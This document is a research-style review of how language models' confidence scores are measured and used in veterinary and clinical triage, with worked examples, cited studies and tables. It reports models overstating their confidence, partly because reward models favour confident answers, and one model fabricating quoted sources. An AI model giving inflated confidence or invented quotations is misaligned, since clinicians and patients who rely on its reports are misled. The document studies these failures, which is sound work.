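A clinic testing Phi 3 on its own records would need far fewer reports to estimate the model's recall for deaths than to estimate how often its "Death" answers are right. Of 300 reports with the same mix, 45 would be deaths, and Phi 3 would find about 3 of them. The 95% interval for recall would run from about 2% to 18%, which is narrow enough to show that the model misses most deaths. But Phi 3 would answer "Death" only about 8 times, and 3 right answers out of 8 are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 75%.

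### Remedies that change the scores

A common remedy for a rare class is undersampling, which means leaving out some of the more frequent cases during training. Sholehrasa and colleagues tried it on their conventional models. For a single decision tree, it raised the share of deaths found from 73% to 87% but lowered the share of recoveries recognised from 95% to 86%.

Undersampling also distorts the model's probabilities. If it leaves equal numbers of deaths and recoveries, the model learns from a world in which half of all animals die. To convert its output to the real mix, in which 15% die, one has to adjust the odds, which are the probability of death divided by the probability of recovery:

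real odds = model's odds × (0.15 / 0.85)

A score of 0.80 from a model trained this way corresponds to odds of 4. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated on the balanced data, the real odds would be 4 × 0.176 = 0.71, which is a probability of 0.41.

The study also used confidence to get more training data. About 410,000 reports had an ongoing or unknown outcome, so the researchers had a model predict the outcome and averaged the gap between its probabilities for "Death" and "Recovered" over the course of training. They kept the 30% of predictions with the widest average gap and trained on them as if they were correct.

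According to the abstract, this improved the detection of deaths, particularly for two of the models, but the detailed results are mixed. For XGBoost, another model built from decision trees, the share of deaths detected rose in three of the four training set-ups. For CatBoost it fell in all four, for example from 83% to 80% without resampling, although its overall score (a weighted F1 of 0.95) didn't change. This is possibly because the most confident predictions were mostly recoveries, so the added cases were mostly examples of the class the model already predicted well.

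### Cat records read five times

Answer consistency can also look good on average and fail on the rarer label. In *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*, Wulcan, Jacques and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the records of 250 cat visits to a teaching hospital in California. For each record, the model answered true or false to whether the cat currently or recently had each of six signs linked to chronic bowel disease: poor appetite, excessive appetite, vomiting, weight loss, diarrhoea and constipation. Three veterinarians and two veterinary students answered the same 1,500 questions, and their majority answer became the reference label.

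The researchers ran every record five times at each of three temperatures. At temperature 0, the runs agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.98. At temperature 1, the average kappa was 0.93, still higher than the 0.80 between pairs of people.

GPT-4o's most common answer at temperature 0 differed from the majority of the people on 43 of the 1,500 questions, or 2.9%. Answer consistency would have given nearly every answer a score of 1, so its ECE would have been about 0.03. But most signs were absent from most records, and 35 of the 43 errors were signs that GPT-4o reported and most of the people didn't. The median accuracy across the six signs was 99.5% when GPT-4o answered "absent" and 80.7% when it answered "present". A score near 1 is therefore about right for "absent" but nearly 20 points too high for "present".

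One record mentioned a "spit-up phenobarbital pill" that the owner had found on the floor. GPT-4o classified this as vomiting in every run, but none of the five people did. Wulcan and colleagues conclude that a single run is enough at temperature 0. That is a reasonable way to save money, but it also means that extra runs rarely help detect an error.

Disagreement between people was a much better warning of error. Of GPT-4o's 43 errors, 35 were on questions where at least one person had sided with it against the majority. The researchers planned their sample on the assumption that a sign would be present 15% of the time. If that was right, the kappas suggest that two people gave different answers to about 5% of the questions, and that roughly 130 to 190 of the 1,500 questions split the group of five. GPT-4o's error rate would then be about 18 to 27% on the questions that split the group and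 0.6% on the rest.

### What counts as an error

An apparent error can depend heavily on the label. In 22 of GPT-4o's 43 errors, the five people had split three to two, so one changed vote would have made GPT-4o's answer right. They had split four to one in another 13, and all five disagreed with GPT-4o in only 8.

GPT-4o was right 97.1% of the time if all 43 count as errors, and 99.5% of the time if only those 8 do. A model with an average confidence of 98% would be slightly overconfident by the first standard and slightly underconfident by the second, and these labels don't show which standard is correct.

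In some cases, GPT-4o disagreed with the label and was probably right. One cat weighed 20.5 pounds in November 2000 and 16.5 pounds the following June. Every run of GPT-4o reported weight loss, as did two of the five people. The other three answered "false" without citing the weights, which they had apparently overlooked.

Many of the other disagreements were about timing. One record described a cat that had been eating too much at an earlier visit but was eating less after treatment, so it was unclear whether excessive appetite was "recently present". For questions like this, a study could record how its readers' answers were divided instead of assigning a single label, as it could for triage levels on which nurses disagree.

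### What veterinary studies test

No published veterinary study, including those from the Kansas State group, appears to have measured a language model's calibration or plotted the density of its confidence scores.

*Generative AI in Veterinary Pathology* (Di Napoli, Zumbo and colleagues, 2026) gave a model based on GPT-5 pictures of 51 skin tumours from dogs and asked it for its three most likely diagnoses, with percentages that added up to 100%. These percentages could have been used to check calibration, but the results cover only the accuracy of the final diagnosis, not whether the percentages matched it.

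The final diagnosis was fully right for 34 tumours (67%) and at least partly right for 46 (90%). "Partly right" usually meant the right family of tumour but the wrong type. If the model had given its final diagnoses an average confidence of 80%, it would have been overconfident by 13 points counting only fully right diagnoses as correct, and underconfident by 10 points counting partly right ones too. The larger count also includes benign melanocytomas that the model called melanomas, which an owner deciding about surgery would probably not consider partly right.

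Making three percentages add up to 100% also leaves no probability for any other diagnosis. If the true diagnosis is missing from the list for 10% of tumours, the percentages should add up to 90% on average.

The nearest thing to a confidence distribution comes from *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which covers exotic pets, aquatic species and tropical plants. A language model extracted facts about each species and labelled its confidence in each one. For the range of water temperatures a species needs, it labelled 47,337 of 47,391 entries "high". The paper says this is a description and not a calibration result, but also claims that the model is "reliably less certain on traits where uncertainty is appropriate". The distribution can't establish that claim without a check of sample entries at each confidence level.

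Other recent tests measure the quality of answers. For *PETQA*, Kim, Ham and colleagues (2026) collected pet owners' questions about dogs and cats from a South Korean website, with answers by verified veterinarians. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, on 2,000 text-only questions, and those that can read images on another 2,000 with pictures. They measured how closely each answer matched the veterinarian's in wording, meaning and facts. GPT-4o also rated how helpful each answer was, from 1 to 5, without seeing the veterinarian's answer.

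None of these is a confidence score, but the helpfulness ratings, like a confidence score that barely varies, hardly distinguish answers that name the veterinarian's diagnosis from answers that don't. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to 694 text questions that asked for a diagnosis, 510 named at least part of the condition the veterinarian had given, and 184 named none of it. The average helpfulness rating was 4.947 for the first group and 4.929 for the second.

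An expert who checked 100 of the question-and-answer pairs judged the veterinarian's answer correct in 85. If a calibration study used these answers as labels, label errors could therefore account for up to about 15 points of the miscalibration it measured. Exam questions avoid some of these errors. *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations* compared the answer key with answers from several models from around the start of 2025, including ChatGPT o1 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Agreement was strongest on questions about cats and less common farm animals and weakest on dogs and exotic species, so a clinic that treats mostly dogs shouldn't rely on an average over all species.

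In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) score a model's answers so that more harmful errors count for more. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, rates each from 1 to 5 for the harm it would do if wrong, and checks whether the sources quoted in the answer support it. A claim with a harm rating of w has a weight of w^2.426, and the score is the supported claims' share of the total weight. They chose this power so that, in an answer with one claim at each level, the most dangerous claim carries half the weight. If only that claim is unsupported, the answer scores 0.5, although 80% of its claims have support.

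The method checks claims against the quoted text, so a claim can pass even if the source is wrong. The quotations themselves aren't always real, and the six models the researchers tested differed widely. About 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched the source word for word on the cited lines, compared with 42% of Mistral Small 4's. Mistral Small 4 wholly or partly fabricated more than 14% of its quotations.

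### What vendors disclose

Clinics mostly buy finished products, and the vendors publish very little about them. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) examined the public documents, as of November 2025, for 71 veterinary AI products on the North American market. Forty-seven processed or generated text, 19 analysed medical images and 5 had more specialised uses. The audit checked for 25 items, such as the size of the training data, accuracy on an independent test set and known failures.

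Vendors disclosed an average of 6.4% of the items per product, and none for 45 of the 71 products. They gave accuracy figures or peer-reviewed evidence for seven of the 19 imaging products but only one of the 47 text products. Only one vendor described the species, breed, age and sex of the animals in its data or gave results for separate groups. No federal rule in North America requires such tools to be approved before sale, so vendors don't have to produce these figures for a regulator.

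One of the 25 items was a calibrated confidence or risk score provided with the output. Since 45 products disclosed nothing, at most 26 could have met this item. Brundage counted only what anyone can read without contacting the vendor, and some companies may show customers more during the sales process. He also did not count accuracy claims that lacked details such as a sample size or a citation.

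Vendors published confidence intervals for three imaging products and no text products. These intervals describe how precisely the vendor has measured a product's average accuracy, though Brundage treats them as information about how uncertain the model is. A product could have a very narrow interval around 85% accuracy and still, like Phi 3 in the illustration, give a veterinarian no way to tell which animals are likely to die.

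## Experiments on why models overstate their confidence

The clinical studies found overconfidence in finished models but can't identify its cause, because models from different developers differ in too many ways. Stronger evidence comes from changing one suspected cause, in the training or the prompt, and measuring whether confidence changes. Researchers have tested four explanations, nearly all on general rather than medical questions.

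### Reward models that favour confident answers

Most chat models go through preference training. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that reads a response and returns a single number R. The training minimises

loss = −ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. If the reward model gives extra points for something other than quality, the language model learns to produce that too.

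Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of responses from a public test set and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each, with a random number from either a high range (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in that number, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even if the response was the worse of its original pair. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score.

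This establishes the bias in the reward models, but not that it makes language models overconfident. To test that, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with different rewards. In the first method, PPO-M, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation:

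reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, and s is the confidence score on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average reward is 1.0, a response with r = 1.5 gets an adjusted reward of 1.9 when its stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.3 when it is 0.3. A poor response with r = 0.5 gets 0.1 when its stated confidence is 0.9 and 0.7 when it is 0.3. Neither method requires labels showing which answers are right, because both use a high reward as a sign of a good answer.

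These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning, averaged here over the six test sets:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO with requests for a confidence score | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| The same requests, retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
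| Recalculated reward (PPO-C) | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for this model the average ECE fell slightly. Confidence probably did rise, but accuracy rose more. If every bin is overconfident, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and that sum went from 94% to 95%.

The third and fourth rows are the better test because they differ only in the reward model. The ordinary prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had few chances to reward a high one. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, confidence rose to the top of the scale. On two of the six test sets, the ECE equalled the error rate and the AUROC was exactly 0.5, as they would be if the model rated every answer 10 out of 10. Retraining the reward model prevented this, which is good experimental evidence that a biased reward can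 cause overconfidence, at least in small models from 2023 and 2024.

The score distributions changed less than the ECE might suggest. PPO-M gave somewhat fewer 10s than ordinary PPO and somewhat more low scores. Using questions about common misconceptions, the researchers also recorded the log-probability of each numeral from 0 to 10 at the position where the model writes its confidence. In their density plot, 10 stood out for ordinary PPO and 9 for PPO-M. They conclude that the model favours certain numerals instead of choosing at random. However, a tall peak in such a plot means that a numeral had about the same log-probability on most questions, so it shows a preference for that numeral only if the peak is near 0, where the probability is close to 1. Moving from 10 to 9 also lowers confidence by only 10 percentage points, and PPO-M still had an ECE of 0.40 on these questions.

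Developers can reduce overconfidence by changing the reward, as we would expect if a biased reward is the cause. But judging by the AUROCs, both methods mostly lowered the scores without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A related method for direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, improved this separation more, raising Mistral 7B's average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. A clinic can't apply any of these methods to a closed model, because they require retraining it.

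### Instruction tuning and polarised token probabilities

Training can distort token probabilities as well as stated confidence. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) studied token probabilities on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with reasoning models and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one of the four answer letters, a pattern the researchers call polarisation. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception.

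Reasoning models differed by provider. The written reasoning of two DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3 compared several options, and their final probabilities stayed more evenly spread. The reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their probabilities were polarised. Müller and colleagues suspect that training recipes explain the difference, but they call this a hypothesis because the providers don't disclose the recipes. With only one or two reasoning models per provider, the pattern could easily have other causes. The Magistral result is especially doubtful because the model's reasoning almost never finished within the token limit. The researchers cut it off and added a sentence telling the model to answer.

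A comparison of the same models before and after tuning comes closer to an experiment. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* includes one for six open models on general knowledge questions. It also separates tuning from the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the model's. The ECE here covers the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one:

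| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average of all six | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, so the worse calibration can't come from a loss of knowledge. Most of the increase in ECE came with tuning, and the chat format added a little. The format's effect is causal, because the researchers changed only the prompt. The effect of tuning is also causal in a sense, since both models in each pair start from the same network, but tuning combines several stages of training and the comparison can't separate them.

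Polarised scores near 1 are overconfident only if accuracy is lower. Müller and colleagues write in their discussion that a polarised model has lost any ability to discriminate, so no later correction can repair its scores. This is true if the scores are identical, but on the Spanish residency exam, Gemma 3 27B's token probabilities discriminated well even though nearly all the probability went to the chosen answer. A hospital should therefore measure the AUROC of unrounded token probabilities before rejecting them.

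If polarisation is the problem, answer consistency should be better calibrated, since it measures agreement between runs rather than the probabilities within a single run. In the same benchmark, it was the only one of four methods that was well calibrated on long answers to science and mathematics questions. In the ultrasound study, however, agreement between runs was clearly overconfident, so the benchmark result can't be assumed to hold everywhere.

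### The same answer from the model or from the user

The chat format has a larger effect when a model rates an answer that is already in the conversation. The main experiment in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gave each model a question with four options and one of those options as the answer, placed in either the model's own turn or the user's. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be correct. The experiment repeated this for all four options, so both conditions contained the same right and wrong answers.

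Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. Confidence rose by an average of 16 percentage points when the researchers measured it by the probability of the word "True", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The rise varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 in Qwen3 30B. Confidence rose 11 points in GPT-5.2, the only closed model tested.

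The totals for the four options, which should come to 100%, ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers were attributed to the model and from 135% to 243% when they were attributed to the user. Changing the apparent author therefore reduced the overconfidence, but much of it remained.

The result is surprising because chat models tend to agree with their users, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. That fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence follows commitment to an answer more closely than it follows correctness. However, the model hadn't chosen most of "its own" answers in the main experiment, since the researchers had put every option in the model's turn of the conversation and varied the apparent author. On mathematics and knowledge questions without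 listed options, confidence still rose by 8 to 20 points on average.

The prompts also differed in wording. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and only the user's version introduced the question as one "with answer". The experiment did intervene on the prompt, but it changed several small things at once, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

This explanation suggests the easiest remedy. After a model has labelled a triage note, the clinic's software can open a new conversation, present the note and label as coming from the user, and ask for the probability that the label is correct. In the six open models, this change lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the type of score, with no retraining. The study didn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the lower confidence scores are any more useful for finding errors.

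### Round numbers and the habit of writing 95

Preference training and ownership can't explain all of the overconfidence in stated scores, because base models have it too. When the same researchers asked the six base models for percentages, the average ECE over the four options was 0.39. Since only a quarter of the options are right, underconfidence can account for at most 0.25 of that. Tuning and the chat format raised the average to 0.61. Some of the base models' error may come from misinterpreting the request, but the error would also be expected if models copy how people write about confidence.

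Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. As in the clinical studies, the scores clustered heavily, and each model's three most common scores made up 78 to 92% of its answers. The two Llama 4 models gave 90 most often. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those.

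The models' preference for numbers near the top of the scale contributes far more to their overconfidence than rounding does. Rounding to the nearest 5 changes a score by at most 2.5 points, while Gemini's scores of 100 were 21 points too high.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. If a stated score marked a position between "no confidence" and "absolute certainty", it should shift with the endpoints, so a confidence of 0.5 should become 80 on a scale from 60 to 100. Instead, scores stayed clustered near the top of the scale, and round numbers remained common even on odd ranges such as 0 to 73. These results are direct evidence that the choice of number depends partly on habit. Changing the range can therefore alter the ECE artificially. A 95 on the scale from 60 to 100 converts to (95 − 60) / 40 = 0.875, so a model that always writes 95 would look less confident even though its output hadn't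 changed.

Every model's confidence scores discriminated slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Meta-d′, a measure of discrimination from psychology, rose from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the scores were normally distributed, AUROC would increase by 0.01 to 0.02. A clinic could switch scales at no cost, but the benefit would probably be small.

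It is harder to establish whether models learn this habit from their training text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier research in which phrases of strong certainty in the prompt lowered accuracy, and interprets this as a sign that models imitate expressions of confidence. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) searched for the source directly in the public training data of open models. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the score. They then estimated each text's influence from how similarly the network would change if it were trained on that text or on the model's output.

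In OLMo2 13B, the texts about confidence had more influence than the texts about the subject in about 56% of the pairwise comparisons. In the smaller OLMo2 7B, the result was the opposite, with the texts about the subject having more influence in about 59%. This evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the models without the texts. The results also barely changed when Xia and colleagues left the confidence score out of the calculation. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the method can't explain why a model wrote 95 for one answer and 60 for another.

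If habit is the cause, training a model on scores that match its accuracy, or correcting its scores afterwards, should help more than telling it to use the whole scale. A correction could replace GPT-5.2's scores of 95 with 85. This would remove the overconfidence at that score on these questions, but it wouldn't help a nurse choose which of those answers to check first, because they would all still have the same score.

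## Using a confidence threshold to decide which cases a person checks

How sure a model must be before a clinic acts on its answer unchecked depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a needless referral costs 1 unit and a missed emergency costs 20. If the chance of an emergency is p, then

average cost of referring = 1 × (1 − p)

average cost of staying home = 20 × p

These are equal at p = 1/21, so the clinic should refer any patient whose chance of an emergency exceeds about 4.8%.

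If a missed emergency costs 20 and an unnecessary referral costs 1, the better choice depends on p, the probability of an emergency. An answer of "not an emergency, 97%" implies that p is 0.03. Staying home then costs 0.60 on average and referring costs 0.97, so the patient should stay home. But if answers with that score are right only 85% of the time, p is 0.15, and staying home costs 3 on average while referring costs 0.85. Trusting the score then costs the clinic about three and a half times as much as referring all these patients.

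Overconfidence causes harm here because the model's stated confidence (97%) is above the threshold and its actual accuracy (85%) is below it. If its confidence had been 80% and its accuracy 65%, it would have been slightly more overconfident, but the clinic would refer the case at either figure. The two labels also need different thresholds. The clinic can accept "not an emergency" only at a confidence of 95.2% or more, but it can refer an "emergency" at any confidence above 4.8%. The studies below apply one threshold to all answers and count every error the same, so their results don't carry over directly to a setting where one kind of error is so much worse than the other.

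### Coverage and error among accepted cases

With a single threshold, the clinic accepts every answer that scores at or above it and sends the rest to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = accepted answers / all answers

error among accepted cases = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

For the 200 patient notes in the worked example, the possible thresholds give:

| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Wrong | Error among accepted cases |
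|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 50% | 20 | 20.0% |
| 0.90 | 160 | 80% | 35 | 21.9% |
| 0.80 | 190 | 95% | 44 | 23.2% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100% | 48 | 24.0% |

If a nurse reads half the notes, the error rate among the rest falls only from 24% to 20%, and no other threshold lowers it further. Replacing each score with the model's accuracy at that score, which brought the ECE to 0 earlier, wouldn't help. The notes would stay in the same order, so the clinic would have the same four choices of which notes to check.

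With a more informative score, raising the threshold increases accuracy but reduces coverage, the share of recommendations accepted. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports this trade-off for prescriptions. In one group of patients, 70% of the system's recommendations were right overall. At a threshold of 0.95, coverage was 14% and 97% of the accepted recommendations were right. At 0.85, coverage was 56% and accuracy was 86%.

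The accepted cases all have high scores, so errors at those scores matter more than the ECE, which averages over all scores. Suppose a model gives 200 answers a score of 0.99 and 800 a score of 0.70, and the clinic accepts only those at 0.99 without a person checking them. If 180 of the 200 are right and the 800 are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.018. If 198 of the 200 and 542 of the 800 are right, the ECE is also 0.018. The clinic accepts 20 wrong answers in the first example and 2 in the second.

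### A score trained on the model's own mistakes

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several confidence scores as thresholds, using 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a general reading test whose answers appear in a given passage. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the AI consulting company that funded the study.

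A program graded the answers. On SQuAD, it counted an answer as right if the answer contained a reference answer without being much longer, or shared nearly all its words with one. By this standard, 81% were right.

The researchers' main proposal is a confidence head, a small add-on that reads the model's internal state. After the model has processed the question and its own answer, its final layer holds 2,304 numbers, z₁ to z₂₃₀₄ once standardised. The head computes

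score = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₃₀₄z₂₃₀₄ + b)

where σ is the function from the reward-model formula, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The head learned its weights w and the constant b from about 75,000 graded answers, while the language model itself stayed unchanged.

The other scores included the model's stated confidence, the average token probability of its answer, and the same model's judgment of that answer in a second call. Another came from Laya, an open model that returns probabilities instead of text. The last column of the table below gives the largest coverage at which at least 95% of the accepted answers were right.

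| Score | Right answers accepted at 0.5 | Wrong answers accepted at 0.5 | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 76.1% | 17.9% | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | 87.1% | 44.4% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 97% | 69.9% | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| Second call as judge | 94% | 59.7% | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 100% | 91.0% | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% |

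At a threshold of 0.5, the head rejected 82.1% of the wrong answers and accepted 76.1% of the right ones, while stated confidence accepted 91.0% of the wrong ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the head's advantage, because 0.5 is a stricter threshold for it than for the other scores. Training gave right answers about a third of the weight of wrong ones, so a score of 0.5 from the head means about a 75% chance that the answer is right.

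Coverage at a fixed accuracy is a fairer test, and the head's lead is even larger on that measure. At 95% accuracy on the accepted answers, it accepted 62.1% of all answers and sent the rest to a person. Of the answers sent for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 5% of those accepted.

A clinic that chose between these confidence scores by expected calibration error (ECE) would have chosen the wrong one. Stated confidence had one of the lowest ECEs, but its highest-scoring answers were less than 90% accurate, so no threshold could reach even a 90% accuracy target. The head's ECE was three times as high because the head was underconfident. A simple rescaling fixed this without changing the order in which it ranked the answers.

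For use with closed models, the researchers also trained three classifiers that read only the text of the passage, question and answer. All three had an AUROC of 0.80, the same as token probability, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%. Coverage at such a strict target depends on how many wrong answers get the highest scores, which can differ between classifiers with the same AUROC.

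The head did less well on six sets of questions it hadn't trained on, where 65% of the model's answers were right. At the same threshold of 0.5, 88% of the accepted answers were right, down from 95%. Even with a new threshold chosen on these questions, coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%. On BioASQ, the only biomedical set, the head's AUROC was 0.78, and 85% of the answers it accepted at 0.5 were right, compared with 73% of all the model's answers.

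These results are good evidence that a threshold on a trained score can work far better than one on stated confidence, at least for this model. They are weaker evidence about stated confidence in general, because a 2-billion-parameter model from 2024 may be unusually bad at judging its own answers. The researchers also did not test answer consistency, the obvious alternative for a clinic that uses a closed model, and have not released their code.

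### Few values, few thresholds

Stated confidence also takes few values, which limits where a threshold can be set. In the worked example, the clinic can have its nurses read 0, 10, 40 or 100 of the 200 notes. If they have time for 70, the clinic can give them only 40, because the next threshold would give them 100. It could add 30 of the 60 notes at 0.90, but it would have to pick them at random because they all have the same score.

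Sun, Sun and Geng measured what they call the score granularity gap in 25 combinations of nine models and three sets of yes/no questions. Stated confidence had a median of six usable levels, and in the median combination 58% of the cases shared a single level. The researchers compared seven ways of building a score, plus token probabilities for the two models that provided them, and measured ranking by how well the scores placed "yes" cases above "no" cases.

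| How the score was built | Calls per case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | Median of 6 levels |
| Token probability, rescaled | 1 | 46 to 91 levels, slightly better ranking |
| Best three sub-questions | 3 | A theoretical upper limit, not a usable method |
| Ten sub-questions, averaged | 10 | Near chance on one of the three question sets |
| Ten rewordings, averaged | 10 | Worse than learned weights on every set |
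| Ten sub-questions, learned weights (with or without rescaling) | 10 | Median of 228 levels when rescaled, better ranking in 4 of 25 combinations |
| Ten rewordings, learned weights | 10 | Better ranking in 9 of 25 combinations |

No method was best at everything. Ten sub-questions with learned weights gave by far the most confidence levels, but they require ten calls and labelled cases for learning the weights. Rewordings improved the ranking mainly in weaker models. Token probabilities gave the most benefit per call, adding many levels with a single call, but seven of the nine models didn't provide them.

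The extra calls seem even less worthwhile on PubMedQA, the only medical dataset. The ten sub-questions ranked cases worse than a single stated score for eight of the nine models, and tied with it for the ninth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking measure (1 is perfect) was 0.943 with the single score and 0.841 with the sub-questions.

Asking for scores with three decimal places doesn't work either. The extra digits were noise, and the ranking got worse in all six combinations the researchers tried.

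The study concludes that stated confidence ranks cases surprisingly well. This doesn't contradict the poor AUROCs in the medical exam studies, because those measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not "yes" cases from "no" cases. A clinic needs to know the error among the cases it accepts without a person's check. Averaged over all levels of coverage, that error was lower for stated confidence in 12 combinations and for the rescaled sub-questions in 10.

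### Thresholds on medical cases

In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models whether single MRI slices of the brain showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On the 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no threshold on any model's stated confidence kept the error rate among accepted cases to 5% or less. With a 10% limit, 24.4% of these slices could be accepted for Gemma 4 12B and at most 2.5% for any other model.

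The labels came from outlines that experts drew using several types of scan, so an abnormality may not have been visible on the slice the model saw. However, the result at 5% was the same for the four models that the researchers retested on clearer cases, which were slices with large lesions and healthy-looking slices far from any outline.

The confidence scores failed to separate right answers from wrong ones because they mostly depended on whether Gemma answered "yes" or "no". Its average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. For "no" answers, the average was 0.905 whether they were right or wrong. At an error limit of 20%, the best threshold accepted 48.3% of the slices, while accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence would have covered 51.9%.

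A threshold like this also depends on how common abnormal cases are among the patients. About 70% of the glioma slices were abnormal, and 17% of Gemma's "yes" answers on them were wrong. If only 10% of the slices had been abnormal, with the same rates of detection and false alarms, 81% of its "yes" answers would have been wrong. Testing on healthy people can be misleading. InternVL2.5 8B was right on 95.7% of slices from healthy volunteers, so it met the 5% error limit on those slices without human review, but it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from patients.

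A threshold worked much better in an emergency department. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 admissions across 12 diseases. The system chooses tests and then a diagnosis using Jev, which scores candidate answers instead of writing text. With the threshold set to accept about half the cases without review, the system accepted 269, of which 265 (98.5%) had the right diagnosis. The cases sent to review included 67 of its 71 errors.

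Easy cases account for part of this. Of the 269 cases the system accepted, 130 were appendicitis, and it classified all of those correctly. Among the other diseases, it accepted 139 of 398 cases (35%) and still classified 97% of those correctly.

The system's confidence also fell when the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones. Overall accuracy dropped to 22%, but only 4.2% of cases passed the confidence threshold. Of those diagnoses, 84.3% were correct, so the threshold held back most of the errors, although the accepted diagnoses were less accurate than with the original test results.

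The researchers compared this single score with answer consistency over five runs of agents built on ordinary language models. Consistency worked about as well here but cost much more. With 269 cases accepted, the agents let through 9 errors using GPT-OSS-120B, 5 using GLM-5 and 3 using Claude Sonnet 5, while Decision2Care let through 4. The five runs cost between $103 and $399 for all the admissions, compared with $1.31 for Decision2Care.

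A clinic can instead let the model choose whether to refer a case, but then the clinic has no threshold to adjust. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three 2026 models the same 200 descriptions of artificial patients and let each model diagnose, ask for more information or hand over to a doctor. The models' choices differed on 137 of the descriptions. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information half the time even when the description already contained everything on record.

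### How a model's answer changes people's own confidence

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person can catch the model's errors, and seeing the model's answer may make this harder. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had 1,161 online volunteers answer yes/no questions on general facts and state their confidence. They could then revise both, either with no help, after seeing a model's answer, or after seeing its answer and stated confidence. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024 and all overconfident on these questions.

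| What people saw | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
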